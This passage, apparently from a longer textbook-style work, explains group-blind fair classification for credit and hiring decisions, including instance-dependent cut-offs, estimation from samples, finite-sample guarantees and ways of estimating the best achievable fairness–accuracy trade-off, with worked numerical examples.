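The solutions so far apply different cut-offs to A and D, so the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. Often the lender does not know the group or is not allowed to use it. It then needs a group-blind rule, which gives everyone with the same features the same chance of a loan.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) start from a distinction in American employment law. Treatment disparity means formally treating members of different groups differently, and impact disparity means that outcomes differ between groups, even unintentionally. A group-aware rule can remove impact disparity only by introducing treatment disparity. A group-blind rule that satisfies a fairness criterion is meant to avoid both.

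### The legal position

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race, sex, religion or national origin when assessing creditworthiness. With some exceptions, such as mortgages, lenders may not ask about these characteristics either. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests for different races or sexes. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give another example, the Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The order weakens the pressure to equalise selection rates but leaves the limits on using group membership in place.

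In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. Such an exception suits group-blind rules, which require group data to build but not to apply.

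### One unknown for each set of features

A group-blind programme has one acceptance probability for each set of features, shared by both groups, whereas a group-aware programme has one for each cell. For the 1,000 applicants, suppose the lender sees only whether an applicant's credit record is strong, middling or weak, and that these levels correspond to the top, middle and bottom cells of each group.

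| Credit record | From A | From D | Would repay | Average score | Probability of belonging to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 200 | 100 | 260 | 0.867 | 2/3 |
| middling | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| weak | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0.167 | 2/3 |

The average score η(x) is the probability of repayment given the features alone. With acceptance probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃,

errors = 510 − 220f₁ + 0f₂ + 200f₃.

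The last column of the table supplies the constraint. In A's selection rate, the coefficient of f(x) is the fraction of A that has features x, which by Bayes' rule is

P(x) × P(A | x)/p_A.

For strong records this is 0.3 × (2/3)/0.6 = 1/3. The lender must therefore know the probability that an applicant with given features belongs to each group, which a group-aware lender never needs. For true positive rates, the lender needs the probability that the applicant belongs to the group and repays, and for false positive rates, the probability that the applicant belongs to the group and defaults.

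Demographic parity becomes (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/3 = (f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃)/4, which simplifies to f₂ = (f₁ + f₃)/2. The best solution accepts every strong record, half of the middling ones and no weak ones.

| Criterion | Errors, group-aware | Errors, group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250.0 | 290.0 |
| Demographic parity | 283.3 | 290.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 285.0 | 290.0 |
| Predictive equality | 272.8 | 299.0 |
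| Equalised odds | 312.6 | 490.0 |

The error counts in the right-hand column can never be lower than those in the left, because a lender who knows the groups can ignore them. Even with no fairness criterion, withholding group membership adds 40 errors, because the lender can no longer tell middling applicants in group A, 60% of whom would repay, from those in group D, 40% of whom would.

Demographic parity then adds no expected errors, because people with middling records are exactly as likely to repay as to default. The lender can accept a random half of them, which selects 50% of each group. Equal opportunity reduces to the same equation here. The lottery now covers 400 applicants instead of 200.

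Under predictive equality, the best rule accepts all applicants with strong records, 4.5% of those with weak records and nobody with a middling one. If the lender accepted only applicants with strong records, the false positive rate would be 7.7% in A and 8.7% in D. To close this gap, the lender has to accept a larger additional share of A's defaulters than of D's. Weak records contain 62% of A's defaulters and 39% of D's, while middling records contain 31% and 52%. Under the group-aware programme, the best rule for this criterion never had to pass over a higher scorer for a lower one in the same group.

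Equalised odds leaves the lender no useful rule. Accepting everyone with the same probability always satisfies both equations, and because the two equations are independent and have only three unknowns, no other rule does.

A single equation has the same effect when there are only two sets of features. In the two-feature population of Agarwal and Deshpande, everyone in A has features x₁, and D divides evenly between x₁ and x₂. Demographic parity requires

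f(x₁) = (f(x₁) + f(x₂))/2,

so f(x₁) = f(x₂). The lender has to treat everyone alike, and because half the population would repay, its error rate is 1/2 whatever probability it chooses. A group-aware lender can achieve 3/8 by randomising. Without a criterion both lenders have an error rate of 1/4, so in this population blindness only does harm in combination with parity.

Real lenders see many more features, which gives them more unknowns than equations and so more ways to satisfy a fairness criterion. Whether they can satisfy it with little loss of accuracy depends on how well the features separate the groups.

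### A cut-off that varies from person to person

The multiplier argument works as before, with group membership replaced by its probability. The lender minimises

error rate + λG(f) = P(Y = 1) + E[f(X)(1 − 2η(X) + λ(P(A | X)/p_A − P(D | X)/p_D))],

where G is A's selection rate minus D's. Each f(x) again has its own term. The inner bracket equals (P(A | x) − p_A)/(p_A p_D), so the lender accepts people whose average score exceeds

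1/2 + λ(P(A | x) − p_A)/(2p_A p_D).

This is Menon and Williamson's instance-dependent cut-off, in the notation used here. If the unconstrained rule favours A, λ is positive, and the lender applies a higher cut-off to anyone whose probability of belonging to A, given their features, exceeds A's share of the population. Under equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the score instead of shifting the cut-off, and it depends on the probability that a person with those features who would repay belongs to A.

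If the features determine the group, P(A | x) is always 0 or 1, and the formula gives the two group cut-offs of the group-aware rule. Menon and Williamson derive the group-aware result in this way, and *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) also treats it as a special case of the group-blind one. If the features contain no information about the group, P(A | x) always equals p_A, every group-blind rule satisfies demographic parity, and the cut-off stays at 1/2.

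Between these extremes, the rule rewards and penalises features because they signal group membership. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a rule that reaches parity between men and women by favouring people in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over people in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. In an invented example, an employer has 1,000 candidates, 500 from each group, and sees their exam results and sub-field. Among candidates with the same exam results, neither sub-field nor group affects how likely a candidate is to do the job well.

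| Results and sub-field | From A | From D | Would do well | Cut-off | Fraction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, machine learning | 240 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 | 1 |
| high, human–computer interaction | 60 | 160 | 80% | 0.44 | 1 |
| low, machine learning | 160 | 60 | 40% | 0.56 | 0 |
| low, human–computer interaction | 40 | 240 | 40% | 0.40 | 1/2 |

With no fairness criterion, the employer accepts everyone with high results and makes 300 errors, whether or not it knows the groups. A group-aware employer reaches parity by also accepting 100 people from D with low results, and makes 320 errors in total. A group-blind employer cannot single out people from D, so it accepts half of the candidates with low results in human–computer interaction. It then selects 64% of each group and makes 328 errors.

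The rule accepts 140 extra people, 20 of whom belong to A. It rejects all 60 members of D who have low results and chose machine learning, although they are as likely to do well as the people it accepts. Lipton and colleagues call this within-class discrimination and show that it arises when other features partly reveal group membership. They also argue that such rules indirectly bring back treatment disparity, which defeats the purpose of leaving out group membership.

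The effects in the example support that argument, but whether they settle the matter depends on why the rule may not use group membership. Someone who objects to decision-makers sorting people by race or sex will also object to sorting them by a stand-in for it. But an employer that does not know its candidates' groups has no better option if it must reach parity. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns that such a rule may amplify the injustice it was supposed to reduce once people respond to its incentives. In this example, a member of D gains by choosing the sub-field where D is already concentrated.

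Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to holding equally risky people to different standards. Group-blindness does not answer this objection either, because a group-blind rule can apply more cut-offs than a group-aware one. The employer's group-blind rule applies four cut-offs instead of two. Under predictive equality, the lender's cut-offs are 0.51 for strong records, 0.74 for middling ones and 0.17 for weak ones.

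Menon and Williamson apply the formula by training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining the two. Changing λ requires no retraining. They tested this on German credit data, using whether a person was over 25 as the group attribute, and found it generally competitive with a method that builds the constraint into training.

### Several classes, and what the group predictor must get right

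Xian and Zhao use one linear programme for both group-aware and group-blind rules, with any number of classes. The unknown π(x, y) is the probability of assigning class y to someone with features x. The programme takes as given the risk r(x, y), which is the probability that y is the wrong class for that person, and the group predictor g(x, k), which is the probability that the person belongs to group k. It minimises the average of Σ r(x, y)π(x, y), summed over the classes, while keeping each group's rate of assignment to a class within the tolerance.

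The group-aware and group-blind settings differ only in g. For demographic parity, a group-aware g is 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others, while a group-blind g estimates membership. For equalised odds, the "groups" are combinations such as "belongs to A and would repay". A lender can't observe these when deciding, so even a group-aware lender has to predict them, which it can do from the scores it already has.

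The dual of the programme yields a weight w(y, k) for each class and group, and the optimal rule picks the class with the lowest value of

r(x, y) + Σ g(x, k)w(y, k),

where the sum runs over the groups. Xian and Zhao call the second term a fairness risk. With two classes and demographic parity, the rule is again a cut-off, equal to the average of one cut-off per group, weighted by the person's probabilities of belonging to each. To break ties, Xian and Zhao add a very small random number to each risk before solving the programme, at almost no cost in accuracy. For the lender, such numbers would decide who is accepted among the 400 applicants with middling records.

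An inaccurate group predictor can make the classifier both less fair and less accurate. If ε is the predictor's average error relative to the size of each group, the gap between groups can exceed the tolerance δ by up to ε. The bound on the lost accuracy is proportional to ε/(δ + ε) except at very large tolerances, so it grows as the tolerance shrinks. Xian and Zhao construct a case of group-blind demographic parity where the loss is within a constant factor of this bound.

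Fairness alone requires much less of the predictor g, and multicalibration is enough. Here, this means that in each pool of people with the same risks and the same predicted group probabilities, the predictions match the actual proportions of each group. The rule uses only these risks and predictions, so it treats everyone in a pool alike, and the group proportions in each pool determine the selection rates.

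A predictor of group membership that is right on average over the whole population can still lead to a rule that violates parity. Suppose the lender's predictor gives every applicant a 60% chance of belonging to A. This matches A's share of all applicants, but A makes up 50% of those with middling records and 67% of the others. The lender would conclude that any rule satisfies parity. It might then accept all applicants with strong or middling records, which selects 66.7% of A and 75% of D.

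A multicalibrated predictor can still be too imprecise to be useful. If the employer predicts the group from exam results alone, the probability of belonging to A is 60% for high results and 40% for low ones, and both figures are correct. But parity then forces the employer to treat everyone alike, and its best option is to accept everyone, which gives 400 errors. Using the sub-field as well reduces this to 328, even though the sub-field does not help predict who will do the job well. A group-blind rule can therefore become more accurate by using features that only help predict the group.

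In experiments on income, reoffending and occupation data, Xian and Zhao found that calibrating the predictors often but not always improved fairness, accuracy or both. Predictors that could use group membership were generally more accurate, and the rules built on them usually came closer to equal rates.

### How much accuracy blindness costs

Hou and Zhang use the multiplier to analyse the effect of excluding group membership. For equal opportunity with two groups, they prove that the group-aware multiplier never exceeds 1, however small the tolerance. The group-blind multiplier can grow in proportion to 1/δ.

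Under demographic parity, a lender that may not use group membership can make far more errors than one that may. Suppose groups A and D have 500 people each, and 255 people in A and 245 in D have a good record. Everyone with a good record repays and nobody else does, so a lender with no fairness criterion makes no errors, and its selection rates for the two groups differ by only two percentage points. A group-aware lender can close this gap by accepting ten more people from D, which adds ten errors. A group-blind lender can only set one acceptance rate for people with good records and one for everyone else, and the groups' selection rates match only if those two rates are equal. It must therefore treat everyone alike, and it makes 500 errors.

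The multiplier is 0.5 for the group-aware lender and 25 for the group-blind lender. If 251 people in one group and 249 in the other had good records, the gap would be 0.4 points. The group-aware multiplier would still be 0.5, but the group-blind multiplier would be 125. The group-blind lender can close the gap only by ignoring the record, however small the gap is.

In the same population, neither lender makes any errors with a tolerance of two points. With a tolerance of one point, the group-aware lender makes 5 errors and the group-blind lender makes 250. Requiring exact equality is therefore riskier for a group-blind lender, who should check how many errors a small tolerance would prevent.

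Hou and Zhang also calculated the lowest possible error rates under equal opportunity for a simulated population with five features.

| Tolerance | Group-aware | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.14 | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| 0.08 | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Part of the difference between the columns is unrelated to fairness, because the group-blind rule cannot use group membership to predict the outcome. The effect of the fairness criterion is easier to see within each column. Tightening the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.08 raises the error rate by 0.6 percentage points for the group-aware rule and by 4.6 for the group-blind rule.

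On real data, barring the rule from using group membership can have a negligible effect on accuracy. Hou and Zhang predicted from American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. At a tolerance of 0.04, the average error rate was 15.1% whether or not the rule could use group membership, and at 0.10 it was 15.0% in both cases. The fairness criterion hardly reduced accuracy in either case, so there was little loss for the restriction to increase.

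Blindness also makes the multiplier λ harder to find. Once the lender has to estimate group probabilities, the gap may no longer fall steadily as λ rises, so bisection can fail. Hou and Zhang suggest trying a grid of values instead, although bisection worked well in their experiments.

### Several group attributes at once

A lender may have to satisfy a criterion for both sex and race. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* derives the optimal rule for this case, with or without group membership as an input. Its main version treats every combination, such as women of one race, as a group of its own. For demographic parity with equal costs, its formula for the cut-off simplifies to

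1/2 + Σ λ_m(P(m | x)/p_m − 1),

where the sum runs over the groups m, each with its own multiplier λ_m. A group raises or lowers a person's cut-off only to the extent that their features make membership more or less likely than the group's share. The other criteria use the probabilities of belonging to a group and having a given outcome.

The paper also covers the weaker requirement of fairness for each attribute separately. A rule can meet this requirement and still treat combinations of attributes very unequally. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in each of the four combinations of two sexes and two races. If it accepts all the men of one race, all the women of the other, and no one else, the selection rate is 50% for each sex and each race, but 100% or 0% for each combination. Requiring equal rates across combinations rules this out, but the lender then has to predict membership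 of smaller groups.

In the paper's experiments, the difference between group-blind and group-aware rules was larger on the COMPAS data than on census income data. The suggested reason is that the COMPAS dataset is smaller, which makes the outcome and group probabilities harder to estimate.

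## Working from samples instead of a known distribution

A real lender has only records of past applicants, each with features, a group and an outcome. It must use them to estimate the true scores and everything else that the linear programme takes as given. Errors in these estimates can make the resulting rule less accurate than the optimum, less fair than the lender believes, or both.

### The procedure

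The lender first divides its records at random into training, calibration and test data. Jiang and Dobriban, for example, use 30%, 35% and 35%. Five steps follow:

1. Fit a model to the training data that estimates each applicant's score from their features and group.
2. Calibrate the scores within each group, using the calibration data. If 40% of the people in D with an estimated score near 0.5 repaid, change 0.5 to 0.4.
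3. Estimate the group shares, the fraction of positives in each group and the distribution of calibrated scores, also from the calibration data.
4. Solve the programme with these estimates in place of the true values.
5. Count the errors and measure the gap between the groups on the test data.

Separate data are necessary because a model partly fits chance patterns in its training data, so its scores look more accurate there than they are for new applicants. Solving the programme has a similar effect, since the rule that looks best on the calibration data often does so partly by chance.

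The final check needs a large test set to be precise. Suppose the test data consist of 1,000 applicants like those in the example, and the rule's true acceptance rate for repayers is 88.2% in both groups. With 340 repayers from A and 170 from D, the measured gap would fall within about 5.9 percentage points of zero 95% of the time. Narrowing this margin to one point would take about 35,000 test applicants. A lender that has only observed repayment by people it accepted must also guess whether everyone else would have repaid.

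### What an error in each estimate damages

For a group-aware rule, the damage depends on which estimate is wrong.

| Estimate | What an error damages | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Order of applicants within a group | accuracy | more errors on the test data |
| Values of the scores | accuracy, and also fairness if the lender calculates true or false positive rates from them | predicted and actual repayment differ among people with similar scores |
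| Distribution of scores in a group | fairness under every criterion, and accuracy | selection rates on the test data differ from those planned |
| Fraction of positives in a group | fairness under criteria that use outcomes | the predicted number of repayers is wrong |
| Group shares | accuracy only | comparison with the actual mix of applicants |

Suppose the lender gets every score right except the one for D's 0.4 cell, which it estimates at 0.3. Under demographic parity, it then calculates the averaged score S as 0.48 instead of 0.52 for selection rates between 1/3 and 2/3, so it chooses a rate of 1/3 and makes 13.3 more errors than necessary. The groups' selection rates are still equal.

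Under equal opportunity, the same mistake makes the rule unfair. The lender believes that D has 150 repayers, 80 of them in the top cell. Its programme accepts only that cell in D, for an estimated true positive rate of 53.3%, and sets A's rate to match. But D has 170 repayers, so its true positive rate is 47.1%, and the gap is 6.3 points instead of the zero the lender calculated.

Calibration would reveal this mistake, because 40% of the people with an estimated score of 0.3 repay. The lender can also count how many of the actual repayers in the calibration data a rule accepts, instead of relying on the scores.

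Hou and Zhang take this second approach and compare it with the plug-in rule from *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints*, which calculates the gap from estimated scores. On their simulated population with five features, they used 1,000 people for training and 1,000 for calibration, and set the tolerance on true positive rates at 8 points. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

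| Group-aware rule | Average gap | Gap exceeded in 5% of runs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule | 11.2 points | 25.2 points | 17.9% |
| Hou and Zhang's rule | 3.5 points | 7.8 points | 18.3% |
| True optimum | | | 16.1% |

Only part of the difference comes from counting, because Hou and Zhang also leave a safety margin by aiming for a smaller gap than the tolerance allows.

### Bounds that depend on the quality of the estimates

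Hardt and colleagues bound the accuracy lost under equalised odds and equal opportunity when the scores are wrong. Let R* be the true score and R the estimated one. For each group, each outcome and each cut-off, compare the fraction of people whose R exceeds the cut-off with the fraction whose R* does. The largest of these differences is the conditional Kolmogorov distance, d(R, R*). If each error costs at most 1, some fair rule based on R satisfies

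expected cost ≤ expected cost of the best fair rule + 2√2 · d(R, R*).

The proof uses ROC curves. Replacing R* by R at the same cut-off changes the true and false positive rates by at most d each, so by Pythagoras's theorem the point on the curve moves by at most √2·d. Each group's region under R therefore contains a point within √2·d of the optimum. These two points may differ, but equalised odds needs a single point in both regions. The line from (0, 0) to the point with the higher false positive rate stays inside that point's region, and the line from the other point to (1, 1) stays inside the other region. If the lines cross, the crossing point is in both regions and at most 2d from the optimum. If they don't, one of the original points lies in both. The expected loss is a weighted sum of the two rates, with a weight vector of length at most √2, so it rises by at most √2 × 2d.

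The theorem assumes that the joint distribution of estimated score, group and outcome is known, so the rule is exactly fair and errors in the scores affect only its accuracy. The bound can be very loose. In the example, 60.9% of D's defaulters have a true score above 0.35, but only 8.7% have an estimated score above it. The distance is therefore 0.522, which gives a bound of 1.48 on the increase in the error rate, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. The lender loses no accuracy if it knows how the estimated scores relate to outcomes, because the mistake changed the values of the scores but not their order, and the ROC curves depend only on the order.

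Celis and colleagues allow the whole joint distribution to be wrong. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the estimated and the true probability of any event. They also define κ as twice the largest error that the estimate causes in any group's rate under any rule. Suppose the criterion requires the lowest rate in any group to be at least τ times the highest. The rule that their method computes then satisfies

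error rate ≤ error rate of the comparison rule + 2 × total variation distance,

lowest rate ≥ τ × highest rate − ε − κ,

where ε is the precision of their search over bands. The comparison rule is the most accurate one that meets the criterion with κ to spare. Celis and colleagues can't compare their result with the true optimum, because a rule that only just meets the criterion may appear to violate it under the estimated distribution.

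Estimating D's 0.4 cell as 0.3 counts 20 of the 1,000 applicants as defaulters instead of repayers, which is a total variation distance of 0.02. The bound therefore allows 40 additional errors per 1,000, while the mistake adds 13.3 under demographic parity. κ is zero for selection rates, because they don't depend on outcomes. For true positive rates, κ is 0.141 and the actual gap is 0.063.

With many features, hardly any new applicant matches a past one exactly, so the empirical distribution of past applicants is at a distance close to 1 from the population distribution. Celis and colleagues instead suggest fitting a simple model of the distribution, such as Gaussian naive Bayes. The bound then depends on how closely that model matches the population.

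### Guarantees that depend on the number of records

A lender can't compute either of these bounds, because both involve the true distribution. Statisticians have also studied how accuracy and fairness depend on the amount of data.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, derive the minimax rate under demographic parity, which is how fast the best possible method's loss shrinks as the sample grows, for the worst population in a given class. In the populations they consider, the score changes smoothly with the features and few people have scores close to the cut-off. The loss comes from errors in the estimated scores and in the estimated cut-offs, and whichever is larger determines the rate. If the unconstrained rule already meets the tolerance, the cut-offs stay at 1/2 and only errors in the scores contribute to the loss.

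Estimating scores can require a great deal of data. Without a fairness criterion, the loss shrinks in proportion to

n^(−β(1 + γ)/(2β + k)),

where n is the number of records, k the number of features, β the smoothness of the score, and γ a number that is larger when fewer people score near the cut-off. With β = γ = 1 and ten features, this is n^(−1/6), so halving the loss takes 64 times as many records.

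Zeng and colleagues define the loss as the number of errors above the optimum plus a penalty for unfairness, because an unfair rule may make fewer errors than the best fair one. Hou and Zhang object that this measure is always smaller than their own, which compares only fair rules, and that it may understate the difficulty of the problem.

Zeng and colleagues also give a method that achieves the minimax rate and handles ties at the cut-off. They tested it on Adult, a set of American census records that researchers often use to compare fair classifiers, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

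| Tolerance on selection rates | Average gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 points | 79.1% |
| 4 points | 3.3 points | 79.7% |
| 8 points | 7.4 points | 80.3% |
| 14 points | 13.5 points | 80.8% |

Accuracy fell by about 0.13 points for each point the gap narrowed. A small gap remained even when the tolerance was set to zero. The method is guaranteed to keep the gap within the tolerance only in the limit, as the sample grows.

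Hou and Zhang guarantee that, with a finite sample, their rule keeps the gap within the tolerance α with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the population and however poor the initial model. The main condition is that people's scores don't tie at the cut-off, which a tiny random adjustment to the scores can usually ensure.

Their method holds the measured gap below α − ε instead of α. The margin ε has to cover the difference between the measured and the true gap for every possible multiplier at once, because the lender chooses the multiplier after looking at the data. This is feasible because varying a single number produces only a simple family of rules. For equal opportunity with δ = 0.05, the margin is about

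189/√n_A + 189/√n_D,

where n_A and n_D are the numbers of repayers from each group in the calibration data. The theorem also requires α to be at least 2ε. For a tolerance of 10 points, the lender would therefore need about 57 million repayers from each group.

Hou and Zhang did not try to find the smallest margin that works. Their experiments used a margin much smaller than the theorem's, √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the total number of repayers, and the theorem doesn't cover this version. On Adult, with tolerances of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, 5% of the group-aware runs had gaps above 6.0, 7.6, 11.2 and 12.4 points, so the rule exceeded its tolerance more often than intended. Some of the excess may be noise in the test data. The plug-in rule did worse at about the same error rate. Its corresponding figures were 11.5, 12.4, 13.8 and 13.5 points.

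The multiplier determines how much accuracy a safety margin loses. Under equal opportunity, the multiplier for the 1,000 applicants is 0.085, so aiming 5 points below the tolerance adds about 4 errors. A group-blind lender may face a far larger multiplier and so lose much more accuracy for the same margin. Hou and Zhang prove that if the tolerance is too small for the sample, every method that guarantees meeting it loses a substantial amount of accuracy in some populations, and this loss does not shrink as the sample grows.

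### When a small group makes the programme infeasible

Even with badly estimated inputs, a lender can always equalise selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates by rejecting everyone. This doesn't work for ratio criteria such as equal precision, because precision is undefined if nobody in a group is accepted.

Suppose the lender has accurate estimates for A but only 20 records from D, with 5 people in the top cell, 10 in the middle and 5 at the bottom. By bad luck, only 2 of the 5 in the top cell repaid, along with 4 of the 10 in the middle and none at the bottom. The highest estimated score in D is then 0.4, so no rule has an estimated precision or false omission rate above 40% there. In A, 56.7% of people repay. This is a weighted average of the repayment rate among those accepted (precision) and among those rejected (the false omission rate), so at least one of the two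 must be 56.7% or higher. On these estimates, no rule can bring both rates in A within 10 points of those in D, although the lender could equalise them exactly in the true population. In about 6% of such samples, 2 or fewer of the 5 people in the top cell will have repaid.

Jiang and Dobriban ran into this problem with census income data and five groups. When they required equal true positive rates, precision and false omission rates with a tolerance of 5 points, often no rule satisfied the estimated constraints, so they doubled the tolerance. Their method also includes a safeguard that relaxes the tolerances as little as possible when the programme has no solution. A lender that uses such a safeguard should report the final tolerance.

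Even when a solution exists, small samples make its fairness unreliable. Jiang and Dobriban repeated their four-criteria experiment, with tolerances of 5 points, on 50 random splits of the data. The average gap in selection rates was 5 points on both the COMPAS and the census data, but its standard deviation was 3 points on COMPAS and 1 point on the much larger census data. The average gap in precision was 7 points on both. They count a criterion as satisfied if the average is within two standard deviations of the tolerance, which is a lenient test when the results vary this much.

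Safety margins can cause a similar problem. With 51 repayers in the calibration data, Hou and Zhang's smaller margin is 24 points. A lender with a tolerance of 10 points would have to reverse the measured gap to at least 14 points in the other direction, which again exceeds the tolerance. The margin falls to 10 points with about 300 repayers.

### Wrong group labels and changing populations

People may misreport their group, or a clerk may record it wrongly. Suppose the label is wrong for a random 10% of the people in every cell, and the lender uses it both to estimate scores and to make decisions. As before, the lender also sees whether each credit record is strong, middling or weak. The best rule for the recorded groups selects 67.2% of each, so an audit using the same labels would show perfect parity. By true group, the rule selects 66.2% of A and 68.8% of D, and it makes 285.6 errors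 instead of 283.3.

Random mistakes also make the measured gap smaller than the true gap under a group-blind rule. In this example, 93.1% of the people recorded as A belong to A, as do 14.3% of those recorded as D. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between these figures, 78.8%, so a measured gap of 10 points means a true gap of 12.7. Exact parity is unaffected, because a rule with no gap between the recorded groups also has none between the true groups.

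Non-random mistakes in recording group membership can exaggerate a gap. Suppose the only mistake is that half of D's 100 strong applicants are recorded as members of A. If the lender accepts every strong applicant, the true selection rates are 33.3% for A and 25% for D, but the recorded rates are 38.5% and 14.3%. The lender would measure a gap of 24.2 points instead of 8.3.

The population can also change after the lender has estimated everything correctly. Hou and Zhang's guarantee holds for any population, but only if future applicants come from the same population as the calibration data. Celis and colleagues' bounds don't depend on why an estimate is wrong, so they still hold if the lender treats the difference between the old and new distributions as the estimation error. They also cover labels that are wrong only in the data used for estimation.

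The lender can see immediately how a change in the mix of applicants affects parity. If half of D's strong applicants go to a competitor, for example, the rule that used to select two thirds of each group selects only 61.9% of D.

A change in repayment is harder to notice. Suppose a downturn lowers the score of A's 0.6 cell to 0.45 while the mix of applicants stays the same. The old rule then makes 313.3 errors, while the best fair rule for the new population would make 266.7. The selection rates remain equal, so a lender that monitors only those rates would miss the change. Under equal opportunity, the downturn would also open a gap of 1.1 points in true positive rates, which the lender could measure only after loans had been repaid or defaulted on.

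### The optimum as a yardstick for trained classifiers

If a trained classifier satisfies demographic parity and makes 300 errors among the 1,000 applicants, at least 283.3 of those errors are unavoidable, so a better method could avoid at most 16.7. For real data, researchers have to estimate the number of unavoidable errors.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) use such an estimate to separate two sources of unfairness. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data distribution, and they measure it by the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under the fairness criteria, given unlimited data and computing power. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made in developing the model, and they measure it by how far a classifier's accuracy falls short of that limit.

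The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose the credit records of everyone in D are missing, so the lender can only give each of them the group's average score of 0.425. The minimum number of errors under demographic parity then rises from 283.3 to 350, and no training method can reduce it. The lender would have to collect the missing records. "Aleatoric" therefore describes a limit on accuracy set by the available data, and better data can raise that limit.

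To find the limit, Wang and colleagues search over confusion matrices instead of classifiers. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each decision for each group and true outcome. With two groups and two outcomes, its only free entries are each group's true and false positive rates, the same four numbers that Jiang and Dobriban optimise.

The difficult part is deciding which confusion matrices a real classifier could produce. Wang and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues optimised over confusion matrices in 2020 but required only that the entries add up to the right totals. For the lender, this requirement alone would allow a matrix with no errors, although every rule makes at least 250.

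Wang and colleagues instead use a theorem that David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Decisions can't contain more information about a person's group and outcome than the features they are based on. Blackwell's theorem expresses this condition as a set of inequalities, one for each convex function. Because there are infinitely many inequalities, the method starts with a rough approximation of the achievable matrices and tightens it step by step. At every stage the approximation includes some matrices that no classifier can produce, so the method overestimates the achievable accuracy, but the estimate converges to the true limit. The method works for any number of classes and groups, several criteria at once, and rules that are not allowed to use group membership.

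Wang and colleagues compared existing methods with this limit on Adult and COMPAS and found that the best ones came close to it, provided they had enough data. A survey had counted nearly 400 methods for making classifiers fairer, and Wang and colleagues conclude that testing more of them on these datasets brings diminishing returns. However, when one group had more missing data than another, the limit fell and the methods became much less effective.

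### Estimating the whole trade-off curve

Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest error rate for a whole range of gaps, under demographic parity or equal opportunity. They need only a list of scores and group labels, without features or a trained fair classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the list into two parts.
2. Choose a multiplier, and use one part to estimate the group shares or fractions of positives and the resulting cut-offs.
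3. Apply the cut-offs to the other part, and calculate the error rate and the gap from the scores.
4. Raise or lower the multiplier by bisection, depending on the gap, and repeat.

Each multiplier gives one point on the curve, so the search for a fair rule also traces the trade-off. The points are densest near a gap of zero, where the search ends. Sharma and colleagues show that under demographic parity, the multiplier never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population. Under equal opportunity, the limit is the larger of the two groups' positive members as a fraction of the whole population. For the lender, these limits are 0.6 and 0.34, so halving the search range ten times locates the multiplier to within 0.0006.

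The theory assumes that scores vary continuously, but the lender has only six cells, so bisection skips over a gap of zero. A straight line between the rules on either side still gives the exact optimum of 283.3 errors at zero gap, because randomising between those two rules produces every point on the line.

Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows. Their bounds are cautious, requiring about 860,000 scores in the part of the list used in step 3 to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The proofs also assume that the multiplier is fixed in advance, whereas in bisection each multiplier depends on the data. They suggest using a fixed grid of multipliers as one way to obtain a guarantee for the estimated curve.

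The experiments used simulated Gaussian data with exactly known scores, the image dataset CIFAR-10H with scores averaged from human labels, and the Adult dataset with scores from a logistic regression. Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with those of four other methods over five runs. Exp-Grad and Fairret build fairness into training, OxonFair adjusts the cut-offs of a trained model, and MIFPO computes a trade-off curve from calibrated scores. The researchers' curve was below those of Exp-Grad, Fairret and OxonFair throughout and varied least between runs. Many of the methods made more errors than necessary even when the fairness criterion did not restrict them, and the researchers suggest this may be a sign of overfitting.

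MIFPO's curve was lower still in almost all the comparisons under demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO optimises a lower bound on the number of errors, and that this bound may be well below what any classifier can achieve. Comparing a classifier with the bound can therefore make the classifier look worse than it is.

The same caution applies to the paper's own curve when the scores are estimates. Suppose a model gives overconfident scores of 1, 0.7 and 0.1 for A's cells and 0.9, 0.3 and 0 for D's. The lowest possible error rate without a fairness criterion, calculated from these scores, is 15%, but the true minimum is 25%. A lender already using the best possible rule would conclude that it was a poor one. Calibrated scores from a weak model make the estimate too high. If every applicant gets their group's average score, the estimate is 43%. The scores on Adult come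 from a logistic regression, so a curve below those of the other methods does not prove that it is the true limit.

### Limits on any classifier and limits on one model

Jiang and Dobriban use the test outcomes to choose an adjustment, which they call an "oracle". Its score is a generous limit on how well the model it adjusts can do, because the adjustment can fit chance patterns in the test data. Other models may score better than this limit.

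| Yardstick | What it limits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | accuracy of any classifier | correct data distribution |
| Sharma and colleagues | accuracy of any group-aware classifier | true scores |
| MIFPO | accuracy of any classifier, possibly far too generously | scores that represent the population |
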